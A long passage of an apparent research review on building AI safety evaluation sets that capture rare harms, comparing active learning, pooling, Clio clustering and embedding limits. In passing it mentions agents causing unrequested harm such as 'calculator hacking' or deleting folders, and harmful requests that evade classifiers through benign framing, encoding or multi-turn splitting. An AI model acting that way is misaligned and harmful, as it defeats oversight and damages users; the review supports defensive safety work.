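The first sum is large when every seed has a close match in the selection, and the second is large when every selected example resembles at least one seed. The formula compares prompts in the pool only with the seeds, which takes 25 million comparisons for a million prompts and 25 seeds. Comparing every prompt with every other would take about a trillion.

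One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The team made five classes rare, with one rare image for every ten common ones, so the pool of 16,500 included about 1,500 rare images. They held out 25 other rare images as seeds, started with 125 labels and added 125 per round. (The paper also describes the seeds as about three per rare class, which would make 15.) A similar test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had an imbalance of 1:20. A much larger test on ImageNet had a pool of 664,000 photographs, an imbalance of 1:5, 2,500 seeds and 25,000 labels per round.

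The baselines included random sampling, three kinds of uncertainty sampling, BADGE and core-set selection. The seed-based formulas beat the diversity methods by about 10 to 18 percentage points in accuracy on the rare classes. Kothawade and colleagues attribute this to the baselines selecting too few rare images. The formula that needs the least computation did best on ImageNet, where the team had to split the pool into 50 parts to run the more demanding ones.

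A formula that rewarded only resemblance to the seeds did worse than those that also rewarded variety. A competing method that used 1,000 held-out examples instead of 25 found significantly more rare digits in MNIST, but its classifier was only about as accurate as SIMILAR's. Kothawade and colleagues conclude that SIMILAR's finds were more varied, while Zhang and colleagues concluded the opposite from their own tests. Both teams judged variety indirectly, by a classifier's accuracy, so I don't think either result settles how varied an evaluation set built this way would be.

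A classifier's own predictions can also replace a separate set of seeds. In *Minority Class Oriented Active Learning for Imbalanced Datasets*, Aggarwal, Popescu and Hudelot (2022) give each under-represented class a quota equal to the number of examples it falls short of the average class. They fill the quota from examples that the classifier assigns to that class, taking the most certain, the least certain or the most diverse. They expect even wrongly assigned examples to be useful, because labeling them corrects the classifier's mistakes. In an evaluation set, however, a label spent on a harmless prompt that the classifier mistook for a harmful one is mostly wasted. The diverse option is still attractive because it looks for variety only among prompts that are likely to be harmful. Aggarwal and colleagues report beating four baselines, but their datasets averaged about 170 to 230 images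 per class and were much less imbalanced than chatbot traffic.

Lesci and Vlachos tested AnchorAL on text and with a much rarer class, which is closer to the problem of rare harms. In their hardest test, the rare class was Amazon products in the "agriculture" category, which made up 0.09% of the pool. Every method started with 100 labelled texts, five of them from the rare class, and had a budget of 5,000 labels.

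In each round, AnchorAL picks ten varied examples of each class from the labelled set. It retrieves the 50 nearest neighbours of each example from the pool, giving a subpool of at most 1,000 texts. An ordinary active-learning method then chooses 25 of these for labelling. Because the starting examples change each round, the search moves around the pool instead of staying near the first few finds, which is what happens in the missed cluster effect.

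Lesci and Vlachos mainly compared AnchorAL with SEALS, an earlier method that searches among the neighbours of every labelled example, and with random subsets of 10,000 texts. All three used uncertainty sampling to make the final choice. They were scored by how well the classifier recognised the rare class over the whole run. With equal numbers of labels, AnchorAL scored about 20% higher than the random subsets, but only 2% higher than SEALS. It was much faster than SEALS, though, taking 4.4 minutes of computing time compared with 85. Uncertainty sampling on the full pool was so slow that it reached only 475 labels in the six hours allowed.

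According to a chart in the paper, AnchorAL also found more rare examples than the other methods at every point in the first 1,000 labels. But SEALS trained a slightly better classifier on a news dataset where business stories were the rare class. Lesci and Vlachos suggest that the rare stories there may have been close to the initial decision boundary, so exploring further away would have wasted labels.

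When the team replaced the nearest-neighbour search with a small random subpool, the score for the agriculture class fell from 73.5 to 33.6. Retrieving 5,000 neighbours per example instead of 50 also lowered the score, to 68.3, probably because the extra neighbours were mostly common texts.

But AnchorAL was given its five seed examples and didn't have to search for them. If the rare class makes up 0.09% of the data, a team would need to label about 5,600 random examples to expect five from that class, which is more than the entire labelling budget.

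### Starting with no rare example

*Active Data Discovery* (Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) presents a two-phase method for finding classes that have no examples in the labelled set. The first phase looks for varied examples that are unlike anything in the labelled set. People label them, and any that belong to a new class become seeds. Once a round turns up no new class, the second phase looks for more examples like those seeds.

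One MNIST test had seven known digits and three unknown ones. The labelled set had 1,000 images of each known digit. The pool had another 1,000 of each known digit and 50 of each unknown digit, for a total of 7,150 images. People labelled 50 images per round. One sampling variant, which kept avoiding the known digits while it looked for more of the new ones, had found all 150 unknown images by the fifth round, using at most 250 labels. A random sample of 250 images would contain about five unknown ones.

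This is the most impressive count in these tests, but the conditions were very favourable. Handwritten digits are easy to tell apart, and the method had 7,000 labelled images showing what to avoid. A chatbot's ordinary traffic is much more varied than seven digits, and a prompt can be unlike everything in the labelled set simply because it is about an obscure hobby. According to the paper, known examples must be well represented in the embedding space so that unknown ones don't mix with them.

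The rule for ending the first phase would also probably end it long before anyone saw a class as rare as self-harm, unless that phase did far better than random sampling. In the MNIST test, a random batch of 50 would contain an unknown digit about two-thirds of the time. At self-harm's share of 0.04%, a batch that size would contain an example only 2% of the time.

Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues also looked for a rare group inside a known class. Their labelled set had all ten digits in English but lacked three of them in Kannada, an Indian language with its own numerals. The method found more of the missing Kannada digits than uncertainty sampling or BADGE did. A team might have the same problem if its evaluation set covers a harm in English but not in another language.

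Another approach, rare-category detection, tries to find at least one example of every rare class as quickly as possible. A 2007 method by He and Carbonell assumes that each rare class forms a tight clump, and looks for places where the density of examples changes sharply. In principle, this can work even when the clump is in the middle of a common group, where the farthest-point method fails. But it depends heavily on rare classes forming tight clumps. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2023) compared nine methods, including He and Carbonell's, which came second in a search for light-sensitive molecules and last in a search for potential drugs.

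### Rewarding new kinds of finds

Once a method that looks for similar examples finds its first harmful one, it can use its whole budget on that kind of harm. Nguyen and Garnett address this problem in active search, a branch of active learning. Active search tries to find as many valuable examples as possible instead of training a good classifier, so its goal is closer to that of building an evaluation set.

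Their method gives less credit for each further find in the same class. If a set contains m_c examples of rare class c, its score is

Σ_c log(1 + m_c)

The first find in a class adds 0.69 to the score and the hundredth adds only 0.01, so a 2% chance of a first find is worth more than a certain hundredth. The method estimates these chances from the labels of an example's nearest neighbours. It also takes the remaining budget into account, exploring more at the start and collecting more towards the end.

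In one drug-discovery test, the pool had about 102,000 molecules. Nine rare classes, each containing molecules that bind to a particular protein, made up 2% of it in total. Each run started with one known example from one of the nine classes and made 500 queries. Random sampling would find about ten rare molecules. The leading earlier method, ENS, which gives equal credit for every find, found about 415, and the new method found about 269. (The paper prints exactly the same figure of 269.25 for a test with 14 rare classes, so one of the two may be a misprint.)

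ENS found many more molecules than the new method, but they were concentrated in a few classes. Its diversity score was 13.8, equivalent to finding between three and four molecules in each of the nine classes. The new method scored 23.4, equivalent to about 12 in each. For an evaluation set meant to cover nine kinds of harm, a smaller but more diverse collection like the new method's would be more useful.

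The new method measures variety by the classes that people assign, so a strange but harmless prompt does not count as added variety. This is an advantage over methods that measure variety by distances between embeddings. However, the new method needs the number of classes in advance, so someone has to list the kinds of harm before the search begins. Its predictions also depend on neighbours having similar labels. Molecules that bind to the same protein often have similar structures, but prompts that involve the same harm may have little in common.

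Nguyen and Garnett also prove that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible score. Their proof uses pools in which the only clues to a large group of rare examples are almost impossible to find. A real pool may be easier to search, but nobody can tell from the unlabelled data alone.

### What a written description can replace

People can also search for examples using only a description of the class. Attenberg and Provost, in *Why Label When You Can Search?* (2010), compared this with active learning and found that searching can beat labelling when a class is very rare. In active learning, people have to label common examples until a rare one turns up. Someone who knows what threatening hate looks like can instead search for likely phrases and read the results. If one result in 50 is a real example, they can expect to read about 50 prompts to find the first,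 compared with nearly 6,000 if they read at random.

However, Lesci and Vlachos cite later work suggesting that searching for examples is harder and slower for annotators than labelling, can be a poor choice after the initial phase, and depends on people thinking of good keywords. Keywords also favour explicit prompts, so a search for words about suicide will miss someone who only says that their family would be better off soon.

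So it makes sense to search for the first few seeds and then give them to a method such as SIMILAR or AnchorAL. The table compares what each method needs at the start. The datasets differ too much to rank the methods, and the shares are for all rare classes combined.

| Method and data | Needed at the start | Rare share of pool | Labels | Rare examples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, flood tweets | Nothing | 6% | 2,500 of 10,000 | About as many as random sampling |
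| Neighbour links, flood tweets | Nothing | 6% | 2,500 of 10,000 | Over 60% |
| Active Data Discovery, digits | 7,000 labelled common images | 2% | At most 250 of 7,150 | All 150 |
| GALAXY, photographs | A random batch with a rare image in it | 1% | 5,000 of 50,000 | More than uncertainty sampling |
| Diverse active search, molecules | One seed and the number of classes | 2% | 500 of about 102,000 | About 269 |
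| AnchorAL, product texts | Five seeds per rare class | 0.09% | Up to 5,000 | More than SEALS or random subsets |
| SIMILAR, photographs | 25 seeds | 9% | 125 per round | More than BADGE or core-set selection |

The three results in the table that didn't need a rare example to start from all come from pools where the rare classes made up 2% or more. Only AnchorAL's test had a rare class about as scarce as the harms in chatbot traffic, and the method was given examples of that class to start from. Even that test, the newest of these experiments, from 2024, used an embedding model from 2020. Newer embeddings may separate rare classes better, which would help every method that relies on nearest neighbours.

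## Has active learning found rare harms in real text?

In real messages and posts, active learning has found many more examples of rare harms than random sampling would have. In the best-documented case, it raised the share of threatening hate among the labelled samples about twentyfold. But that gain came mainly from a classifier that already had examples of each harm to learn from. There is little evidence that diversity sampling adds anything, and in the only study where clustering was credited with finding a rare category, the difference was three posts.

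### OpenAI's search through its own traffic

Markov and colleagues needed training data for OpenAI's moderation classifier, which covers eight categories. They drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information, and scored every text with the latest version of the classifier. They then chose texts for labelling in three ways in parallel. They picked some at random, so that part of the data kept the proportions of real traffic, some at random from the texts that scored above a threshold for at least one category, and some by uncertainty sampling.

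The team merged the three selections and reweighted them using metadata that the paper doesn't specify, with weights proportional to the square root of the sample count. Presumably, if one group had 10,000 candidates and another had 100, the labels would be split 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. This was the only step designed to make the selection more varied, and it used metadata instead of distances between embeddings.

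To test the procedure, the team trained a first classifier on 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 production samples, and the team selected about 2,000 of them, labelled them and added them to the training data. A second, otherwise identical run selected samples at random. The table shows approximate counts for some of the categories in 6,000 selections.

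| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Examples in 6,000, random | Examples in 6,000, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | 40% | 206 | 2,428 |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 89 | 1,532 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 33 | 385 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 15 | 256 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 5 | 111 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 2 | 40 |

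At these rates, a team that wanted 50 examples of threatening hate would need about 7,500 labels with active learning and about 167,000 with random sampling.

The paper puts the gain for threatening hate at 22 times, but this is very rough because random sampling found only about two examples. A count of two is consistent with a true average from about 0.2 to 7, so the real gain could be as low as 6 times or well over 100. The gain is 39 times if we use the paper's other estimate of the category's share of user prompts, 0.017%.

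Active learning also missed many examples. A pool of 500,000 samples should contain roughly 85 to 150 examples of threatening hate, and the three rounds together found about 40. The procedure also did little to balance the types of harm. Sexual content was 50 times as common as threatening hate in the random selection and still 38 times as common in the active one. Some subcategories had hardly any examples even after several rounds, and the team used a language model to generate more.

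These gains can't be attributed to diversity, because two of the three routes relied on the classifier's scores and the third was random sampling, which wouldn't change the shares. The paper doesn't test the metadata step separately. Markov and colleagues list experiments that combine uncertainty and diversity sampling as future work.

Selecting texts by a classifier's scores also favours harms that resemble its training data. At one point OpenAI's classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. Selecting by those scores would add more texts with hashtags, but not necessarily more kinds of hate.

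The team's quality checks had a similar blind spot. For each category, auditors reviewed ten samples that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the classifier rated more than 50% likely to be undesired. The second group was supposed to show how many cases the annotators missed. But if a message hints at self-harm in a way that neither the annotators nor the classifier recognise, it won't be in either group.

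The classifier improved in every category after three rounds of active learning, but the evidence is weaker for the rarest harms. The team measured the improvement on about 5,500 production samples. If those samples were drawn at random, they would contain only two to five examples of self-harm and one or two of threatening hate.

### Hateful tweets without hateful words

If classifier scores favour familiar examples, a team can use many different classifiers and include some lower-scoring examples. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) does this with pooling, which researchers have used for decades to build test collections for search engines. In pooling, several search systems rank the same documents, and people label only those that at least one system ranks highly.

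Rahman and colleagues began with a large random sample of tweets. They trained five types of classifier on each of five existing hate-speech datasets, then shortlisted every tweet that any of these classifiers scored above a threshold. They picked 4,999 tweets at random from the shortlist, and three people labelled each one. After the team discarded 274 tweets with inconsistent labels, 14.1% of the rest were hateful, compared with less than 3% of Twitter posts overall.

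The team picked at random from tweets above a threshold because it had found that labelling only the top-ranked tweets produced a narrower range of hate. A lower threshold brings in more variety, but also more harmless tweets. In its second route, OpenAI also picked at random above a threshold instead of from the top.

To measure variety, Rahman and colleagues looked for hateful tweets that contain none of the words on a list of known hate words. They defined relative coverage as

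100 × (N − N_w) / N_w

where N is the number of hateful tweets in the dataset and N_w is the number that contain a listed word. Their dataset scored 14.6%. The best earlier one, which combined keyword search with random sampling, scored 10.4%, and datasets built only from keyword searches score zero by construction.

The difference in scores understates how much more pooling found per label. In the new dataset, about 85 of some 667 hateful tweets had no listed word. The earlier dataset had about 430 such tweets, but finding them took nearly 92,000 labels. For every 1,000 labels, pooling found about 18 of these tweets and the earlier approach found about 5.

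However, relative coverage compares only tweets that people have labelled, so it can't measure how much hate the shortlist missed. Four of the five training datasets came from keyword searches, which gave the classifiers little chance to learn other forms of hate. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on earlier datasets as an important limitation.

Their tests suggest the problem is serious. They trained three classifiers on most of the new dataset and tested them on the rest, which included 15 hateful tweets without a listed word. The best classifier recognised four of these 15, compared with 65 of the 119 hateful tweets that did contain a listed word. The other two classifiers recognised two and one of the 15. Fifteen tweets are too few for a precise rate, but classifiers that miss most hateful tweets without a listed word won't be much help in finding more of them.

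Rahman and colleagues also checked whether active learning could have found the same hateful tweets with fewer labels. They gave the model five hateful and five harmless tweets as seeds and had it select one more at a time. Selecting the tweet most likely to be hateful found more hate than uncertainty sampling, especially in the first fifth of the labels. With half the labels, active learning found about 80% of the hateful tweets, compared with the 50% that a random half would contain.

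This search covered only the tweets that pooling had already selected, so the 80% leaves out any hate that pooling missed. Rahman and colleagues expect active learning to do better on the full random sample, where it would have more tweets to choose from. But it would also have to search through far more harmless tweets, so it could do better or worse.

### Uncertainty against diversity on abusive comments

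Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) compared uncertainty sampling with two diversity methods in *Is More Data Better?* and found that uncertainty sampling did better. They used Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks and tweets labelled for abuse or hate. They built pools of 20,000 texts from each source, with abusive texts making up 50%, 10% or 5% of each pool. Each run started with 20 labelled texts and added 50 at a time, up to about 2,000.

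One diversity method was greedy core-set selection, and the other took the texts nearest to the centres of k-means clusters. Both eventually produced good classifiers but needed more labels than uncertainty sampling. On the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, uncertainty sampling needed 220 labels to reach 90% of the score of a classifier trained on all 20,000, and with up to 2,000 labels it reached an F1 score of 0.855, higher than the 0.807 from training on the whole pool.

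Uncertainty sampling also gradually moved towards an even balance of abusive and harmless texts. The GALAXY experiments showed that it can pick mostly common examples when the imbalance is more extreme. Conditions were easier in this study because one text in 20 was abusive, the classifier started from a pretrained language model, and most of the abuse was explicit, according to earlier work that Kirk and colleagues cite.

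These texts were real, but Kirk and colleagues set the proportion of abuse themselves. Rahman and colleagues report that only 0.9% of randomly sampled Wikipedia comments in the original dataset were personal attacks. Its creators added comments from blocked users to get more. The tweets came partly from keyword searches. Both sources therefore already contained much more abuse than ordinary traffic.

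The choice of seeds was critical. When Kirk and colleagues picked the 20 starting texts at random, every run on the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse failed because the seeds didn't include both classes. That was partly bad luck, since 20 random texts from this pool have only a 36% chance of containing no abuse.

The team got around this by searching for seeds with a list of 652 keywords. It treated a text as probably abusive if more than 5% of its words were on the list. This rule missed 72% of the abusive Wikipedia comments and 43% of the abusive tweets. The search therefore started from the most explicit abuse, and an overall F1 score doesn't measure how much of the less explicit abuse it went on to find.

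### Clusters and uncertainty together

Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) make the most direct claim that clustering helps find a rare harm, in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*. They collected about 14,000 posts from 15 Reddit communities, including ones for depression and legal advice. People labelled posts as self-harm, medical advice, legal advice, financial advice, non-medical emergencies, or not harmful.

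Each run started with a classifier trained on 150 random posts. The clustering method divided the pool into clusters and picked the post in each cluster with the least certain prediction. A person labelled these posts, and GPT-3.5 wrote five variations of each, which kept its label. The team then retrained the classifier and repeated the process. After five rounds of 20 posts, the set had 100 labelled posts and 500 variations.

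Hassan and colleagues built three other sets of the same size, one by random sampling, one by taking the most uncertain posts regardless of cluster, and one by core-set selection. The table shows how many emergency examples each set contained, and how well the language model RoBERTa classified the test posts after training on that set. The F1 scores are averages over the six categories, so emergencies count as much as any common category.

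| Selection method | Emergency examples in 600 | Labelled emergency posts in 100 | F1, labelled posts only | F1, with variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering and uncertainty | 30 | 5 | 64.3 | 71.6 |
| Uncertainty alone | 24 | 4 | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| Random sampling | 12 | 2 | 64.2 | 67.2 |
| Core-set selection | 0 | 0 | 63.7 | 66.3 |

The paper argues that clustering finds more examples of under-represented categories, but it reports only the totals of 30, 24, 12 and 0. These totals count each labelled post together with its five variations, so the methods actually found five, four, two and zero posts.

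Chance could easily produce these differences. Emergencies make up 82 of the 2,700 test posts, or about 3%. If the pool has the same share, a random sample of 100 posts would contain five or more emergencies about 19% of the time, and none about 5% of the time. The clustering result would therefore be unremarkable for a random sample. The zero for core-set selection is a little more surprising, but with four methods compared, one result that unusual isn't strong evidence either.

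Hassan and colleagues also point out that clustering gave more even category counts than random sampling, with a standard deviation of 41.4 compared with 57.6. However, their random sample was unusually lopsided. It appears to have contained 30 medical posts, although medical posts are only 18% of the test set. A sample with the same proportions as the test set would have a standard deviation of 45.3, only slightly higher than with clustering.

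The F1 scores favour clustering more clearly, but not for every model. Hassan and colleagues trained five models on each set. With variations included, clustering gave the best score for four, and core-set selection was slightly ahead for the fifth. Without variations, clustering alone had the best score for only two. RoBERTa's gain of 4.4 points over random sampling is an average over six categories, so a gain of 26 points in just one category would produce it. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (79.5% and 78.9%), so much of the gain may have come from the 82 emergency posts.

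Even if the advantage is real, this pool was much easier to search than chatbot traffic. The team chose Reddit communities that matched its categories, and self-harm made up 16% of the test posts, about 400 times its share of OpenAI's user prompts. We therefore can't tell from this study whether clustering would help find self-harm in ordinary conversations.

### Better training data is not better test coverage

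Diversity has also helped in safety training, although a safer model is not in itself evidence of better coverage. Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training examples are harmless. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied this known side effect in *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*. They trained Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added a few safety examples to protect its earlier safety training.

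The team drew the safety examples from a collection of 2,483. They used a language model to sort the collection into harm categories, then took an equal number of examples from each category (stratified sampling). They gave the trained model 700 harmful prompts and used an automated scorer to rate its responses from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). The average score was 2.37 with no safety examples. With 150 safety examples, it was 1.48 for random sampling and 1.32 for stratified sampling.

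The advantage almost disappears at other sizes. The scores were 2.13 and 2.16 with 50 examples, 1.82 and 1.84 with 100, and both 0.64 with 500. It also helped to use only examples in which a model refuses a harmful request, still balanced across categories, which lowered the score with 150 examples to 1.19. A second version of the study, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), reports that this combination also beat random sampling on four other models.

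None of this shows that a stratified set would work better as a test. Training a model on an example about fraud might teach it to refuse harmful requests in general, including those about weapons, but testing it with a prompt about fraud doesn't show how it responds to requests about weapons.

The average score can also hide a failure in a single category. If the 700 test prompts are spread evenly over their 14 harm categories, responses in one category could all become one point more harmful and the average would rise by only 0.07.

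All 2,483 examples came from a collection that other researchers had built for safety training, so the team didn't have to find any rare ones. The study is about how to divide a budget among known categories. Stratified sampling can't add examples of a harm that the collection doesn't contain.

### Does Clio's minimum cluster size remove rare topics?

Anthropic's Clio instead uses clustering to look for harms that nobody has listed. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it as a way to discover "unknown unknowns" in conversations with Claude without people having to read them. A language model describes each conversation, for example by summarising its topic. Clio turns these descriptions into embeddings, groups them with k-means, and has a model write a title and summary for each cluster. Analysts can then browse thousands of clusters.

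Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were generating spam for search engines, and then banned the accounts. Individual conversations in such a network can look harmless, but the pattern becomes visible when many of them are grouped in the same cluster.

Rare harms are less likely to form a visible cluster, partly because Clio protects privacy by discarding any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information could leak from Clio, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that Clio would remove.

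With a minimum of 50, a topic would have to make up at least 0.05% of a 100,000-conversation run for Clio to keep it, even if all its conversations fell into one cluster. Anthropic's researchers found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76 in a run of that size, enough to meet the minimum. Users had actually taken a distorted action in 0.018%, which would be about 18, and Clio would discard a cluster that small.

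A larger run can solve part of this problem because the minimum is a fixed number, not a share. A million conversations would include about 180 of those cases. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a 100,000-conversation run at $48.81, so a million would cost roughly $500. But if the 180 were split evenly among five small clusters, each would have 36 and Clio would remove them all.

The account minimum is harder to get around. If only three people are attempting a particular kind of misuse, Clio will discard their cluster no matter how many conversations they have. This is a reasonable way to protect privacy, but some of the most serious misuse may come from just a few people.

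A rare topic can also disappear without Clio removing anything. If Clio groups the 180 conversations into a cluster of 5,000 about relationship advice, the cluster passes the minimum. But the model that writes the summary looks for common themes in a sample of conversations, and the rare cases make up less than 4% of the cluster, so the summary will probably describe relationship advice and leave them out.

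Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94% of them to the right category. Random guessing would have scored 5%, which suggests there were about 20 categories with perhaps a thousand conversations each. This is a good test of how Clio handles common topics, but it doesn't test whether Clio can find one that occurs 18 times in 100,000.

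So the minimum removes rare topics when a run is small or when only a few accounts are involved, and k-means can hide others inside larger clusters. Clio is better suited to finding a fairly common harm that nobody has thought to test for. Even then, analysts get a description of the harm instead of the conversations, so someone still has to write the test prompts.

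## Which differences between harms does an embedding miss?

A text embedding model learns which texts are similar from pairs that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its paraphrase. Training moves the two texts in a pair closer together and pushes other texts away. A common method is to minimise, for each text q and its partner d⁺,

−log ( exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ_d exp(s(q, d)/τ) )

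where s is cosine similarity, τ is a constant that sets how strongly close rivals count, and the sum runs over the partner and the texts being pushed away. Nothing in this formula refers to harm. Two questions about the same subject may have many of the same good answers, so the model has little reason to move them apart just because people ask them for different reasons.

For this reason, people often claim that embeddings sort prompts by topic and wording more than by intent, severity or context. The tests below mostly support this claim for context and partly for intent, but not for wording, and none of them isolates severity.

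### Pairs of prompts that share words

*Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 embedding models released between 2019 and 2024 using XSTest, a set designed to check whether chatbots refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types, and 200 of them come with an unsafe prompt that uses similar words. The team wrote unsafe counterparts for the other 50.

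Raw similarities aren't comparable between models. Two random prompts have an average cosine similarity of 0.09 in one of the models and 0.72 in another. Kim and colleagues therefore rescaled each score to

(similarity − average for random pairs) / (1 − average for random pairs)

so that 0 means "no more alike than two random prompts" and 1 means identical. A raw similarity of 0.8 becomes 0.78 in the first model and only 0.28 in the second.

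| What makes one prompt safe and the other unsafe | Average rescaled similarity |
|---|---|
| Asking for historical facts, or for a biased opinion about them | 0.637 |
| A safe setting, such as a video game, or real life | 0.592 |
| Discrimination against a nonsensical group, or a real one | 0.531 |
| Defining a harmful term, or putting it to harmful use | 0.520 |
| Private details of a fictional character, or of a real person | 0.503 |
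| The target of an action, such as a fish or a human | 0.486 |
| A word with two meanings | 0.419 |
| Information about a public body, or about a private person | 0.386 |
| Discrimination involving a nonsensical action, or a real one | 0.371 |
| Figurative or literal use of a violent word | 0.359 |

The hardest pairs of prompts for embeddings to separate have the same topic and differ only in the setting or the reason for asking. For example, most of the models put a question about stealing a car in a video game close to one about stealing a real car. If a team labels five random prompts from a cluster like that, all five could be about the game. Pairs with double meanings and figures of speech are among the easiest to separate, though they would be among the hardest if embeddings mainly matched words. They are easy because a new meaning usually brings a new topic, as when "killing" refers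 to a computer process instead of a person.

In a second test, the team had GPT-4 change a few words in each of 939 unsafe prompts to produce five safe versions, and kept the version closest to the original. The average similarity within these pairs ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the embedding model, with lower values meaning better separation. Larger models in the same family separated the pairs better, but doing well on general embedding tests didn't guarantee better separation. Among models trained on public data, the one that did best on those tests scored 0.625, while a related model with less supervised training scored 0.571.

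For clustering, a similarity of 0.6 between a harmful prompt and its harmless twin is a problem only if other prompts about the same harm are farther away than the twin, and these numbers don't include that comparison. Kim and colleagues also studied how harmful prompts group by category, but that test contained no harmless prompts, so it doesn't provide the comparison either.

### A classifier can use what a clustering ignores

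*Reflex-Guard* (2026) gives more favourable evidence. It trains a simple classifier, logistic regression, on embeddings from BGE, a family of general-purpose embedding models. At its default threshold, the classifier wrongly flags 5.4% of benign prompts, and the paper concludes that the embeddings capture intent as well as keywords.

A classifier can detect harmful intent that clustering misses, because an embedding can contain information about harm that barely affects the distances between prompts. Suppose harmful intent moves a prompt by 0.2 in one direction, while a change of topic moves it by 1 in other directions. A classifier can give the first direction a large weight and ignore the rest. K-means adds up squared distances in all directions, so intent contributes 0.04 and topic contributes 1. Separating topics reduces that sum 25 times as much as separating by intent, so k-means will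 separate topics first.

Even the classifier gave low scores to requests that hid their purpose inside a harmless-looking frame, such as research or education. Their average harm probability was 0.05, well below the threshold of 0.25. An average that low puts most of them on the benign side, although *Reflex-Guard* describes them as lying between the harmful and benign groups. Requests in an encoded format averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. So little variation may mean that the classifier was reacting to the encoding instead of the content.

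### Negation, coded language and other languages

*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) illustrates the problem of negation with three short sentences. The first should be much closer to the second than to the third, but most of the general-purpose embedding models it compares don't place it there. One example can't show how often this happens, but a model could place a message in which someone says they have stopped thinking about suicide very close to one in which they say they haven't.

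The evidence on coded language is mixed. *SafeGuider* (2025) studied prompts for image generators, including harmful ones that use innocent-sounding words. Benign prompts and two kinds of attack formed clearly separate clusters in the text encoder's final representation, which suggests that an embedding can sometimes separate disguised harmful prompts from benign ones. However, the attack prompts also included openly harmful ones, and prompts written for an attack dataset may share a style that ordinary users' prompts lack. On real tweets, Rahman and colleagues' classifiers missed most of the hateful ones that contained no listed hate word.

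Unfamiliar names may cause a related problem. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that off-the-shelf retrieval models have predictable blind spots for particular entities. They might miss a new street name for a drug, for example. The same paper cites earlier work in which compact embeddings returned more false matches as the collection grew, so a search that works on 10,000 prompts may do worse on ten million.

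Kim and colleagues used only short, simple prompts in English, so their results may not hold in other languages. Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that selecting prompts by distance can amplify an embedding model's linguistic and cultural biases. They consider the risk highest for multilingual and specialised benchmarks, which they didn't test. A model with little training in a language might group all prompts in that language together, whatever they are about. A diverse selection might then include a few of those prompts and still miss every serious one.

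### Long conversations and agent actions

A harm that appears in only a small part of a long text may have little effect on the text's embedding. The smaller models that Kjorvezir and colleagues used can process only about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the team split longer texts into chunks and averaged the chunks' embeddings, weighted by length. If a conversation had 20 equal chunks and only the last showed signs of risk, that chunk would contribute 5% of the average. The conversation's embedding would probably be close to those of other conversations on its main topic. Embedding each passage separately avoids the averaging, but it misses harms that only become clear over several turns.

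*Steering Frozen LLMs* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) discusses attacks that spread a request over several turns. It recommends features that accumulate over the conversation, such as a running summary or a total of earlier risk scores, and gives reasons but no measurements.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, may cause harm that doesn't appear in the prompt, as in OpenAI's "calculator hacking" cases. Embedding a log of the agent's actions would help with some cases. But deleting a folder looks the same in a log whether or not the user allowed it, so the embedded text would also need to include the user's instructions.

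A similar problem arises with images. In *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) build test items for models that read both images and text. In some of these items, neither the picture nor the question reveals the harm on its own. An embedding of the question alone would place such an item among harmless ones.

### Do the formal limits apply to clustering?

Some researchers have proved that embeddings can't represent everything, however good their training. The best-known recent result is by Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. They imagine a collection of n documents and ask whether, for every possible group of k documents, some query could score that group above all the others. If each group must win by at least 2γ, the number of dimensions d has to satisfy

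C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups. The reason is that queries for different groups must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of such points fit in d dimensions. With a million documents, groups of 100 and γ = 0.1, the formula requires at least 425 dimensions. Groups of 1,000 require 3,296, and the largest embeddings in research have around 4,096.

Sorting prompts into harm categories is a much smaller task because a taxonomy with 44 categories, like SORRY-Bench's, needs only 44 particular groups, not every possible group. The same argument gives 44 ≤ 11ᵈ, which holds with two dimensions. Giving each category its own axis would take 44 dimensions, and even small embedding models have several hundred. So this theorem doesn't explain why a clustering would miss a rare harm.

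Later work also suggests that the number of dimensions is seldom the main obstacle. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove that embeddings can nearly reach the best possible margin and that, for a given margin, the number of dimensions this takes grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document embeddings fixed in 20 retrieval datasets and computed a near-ideal query vector for each question. On nearly every dataset, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents, but trained query encoders rarely got above 50%.

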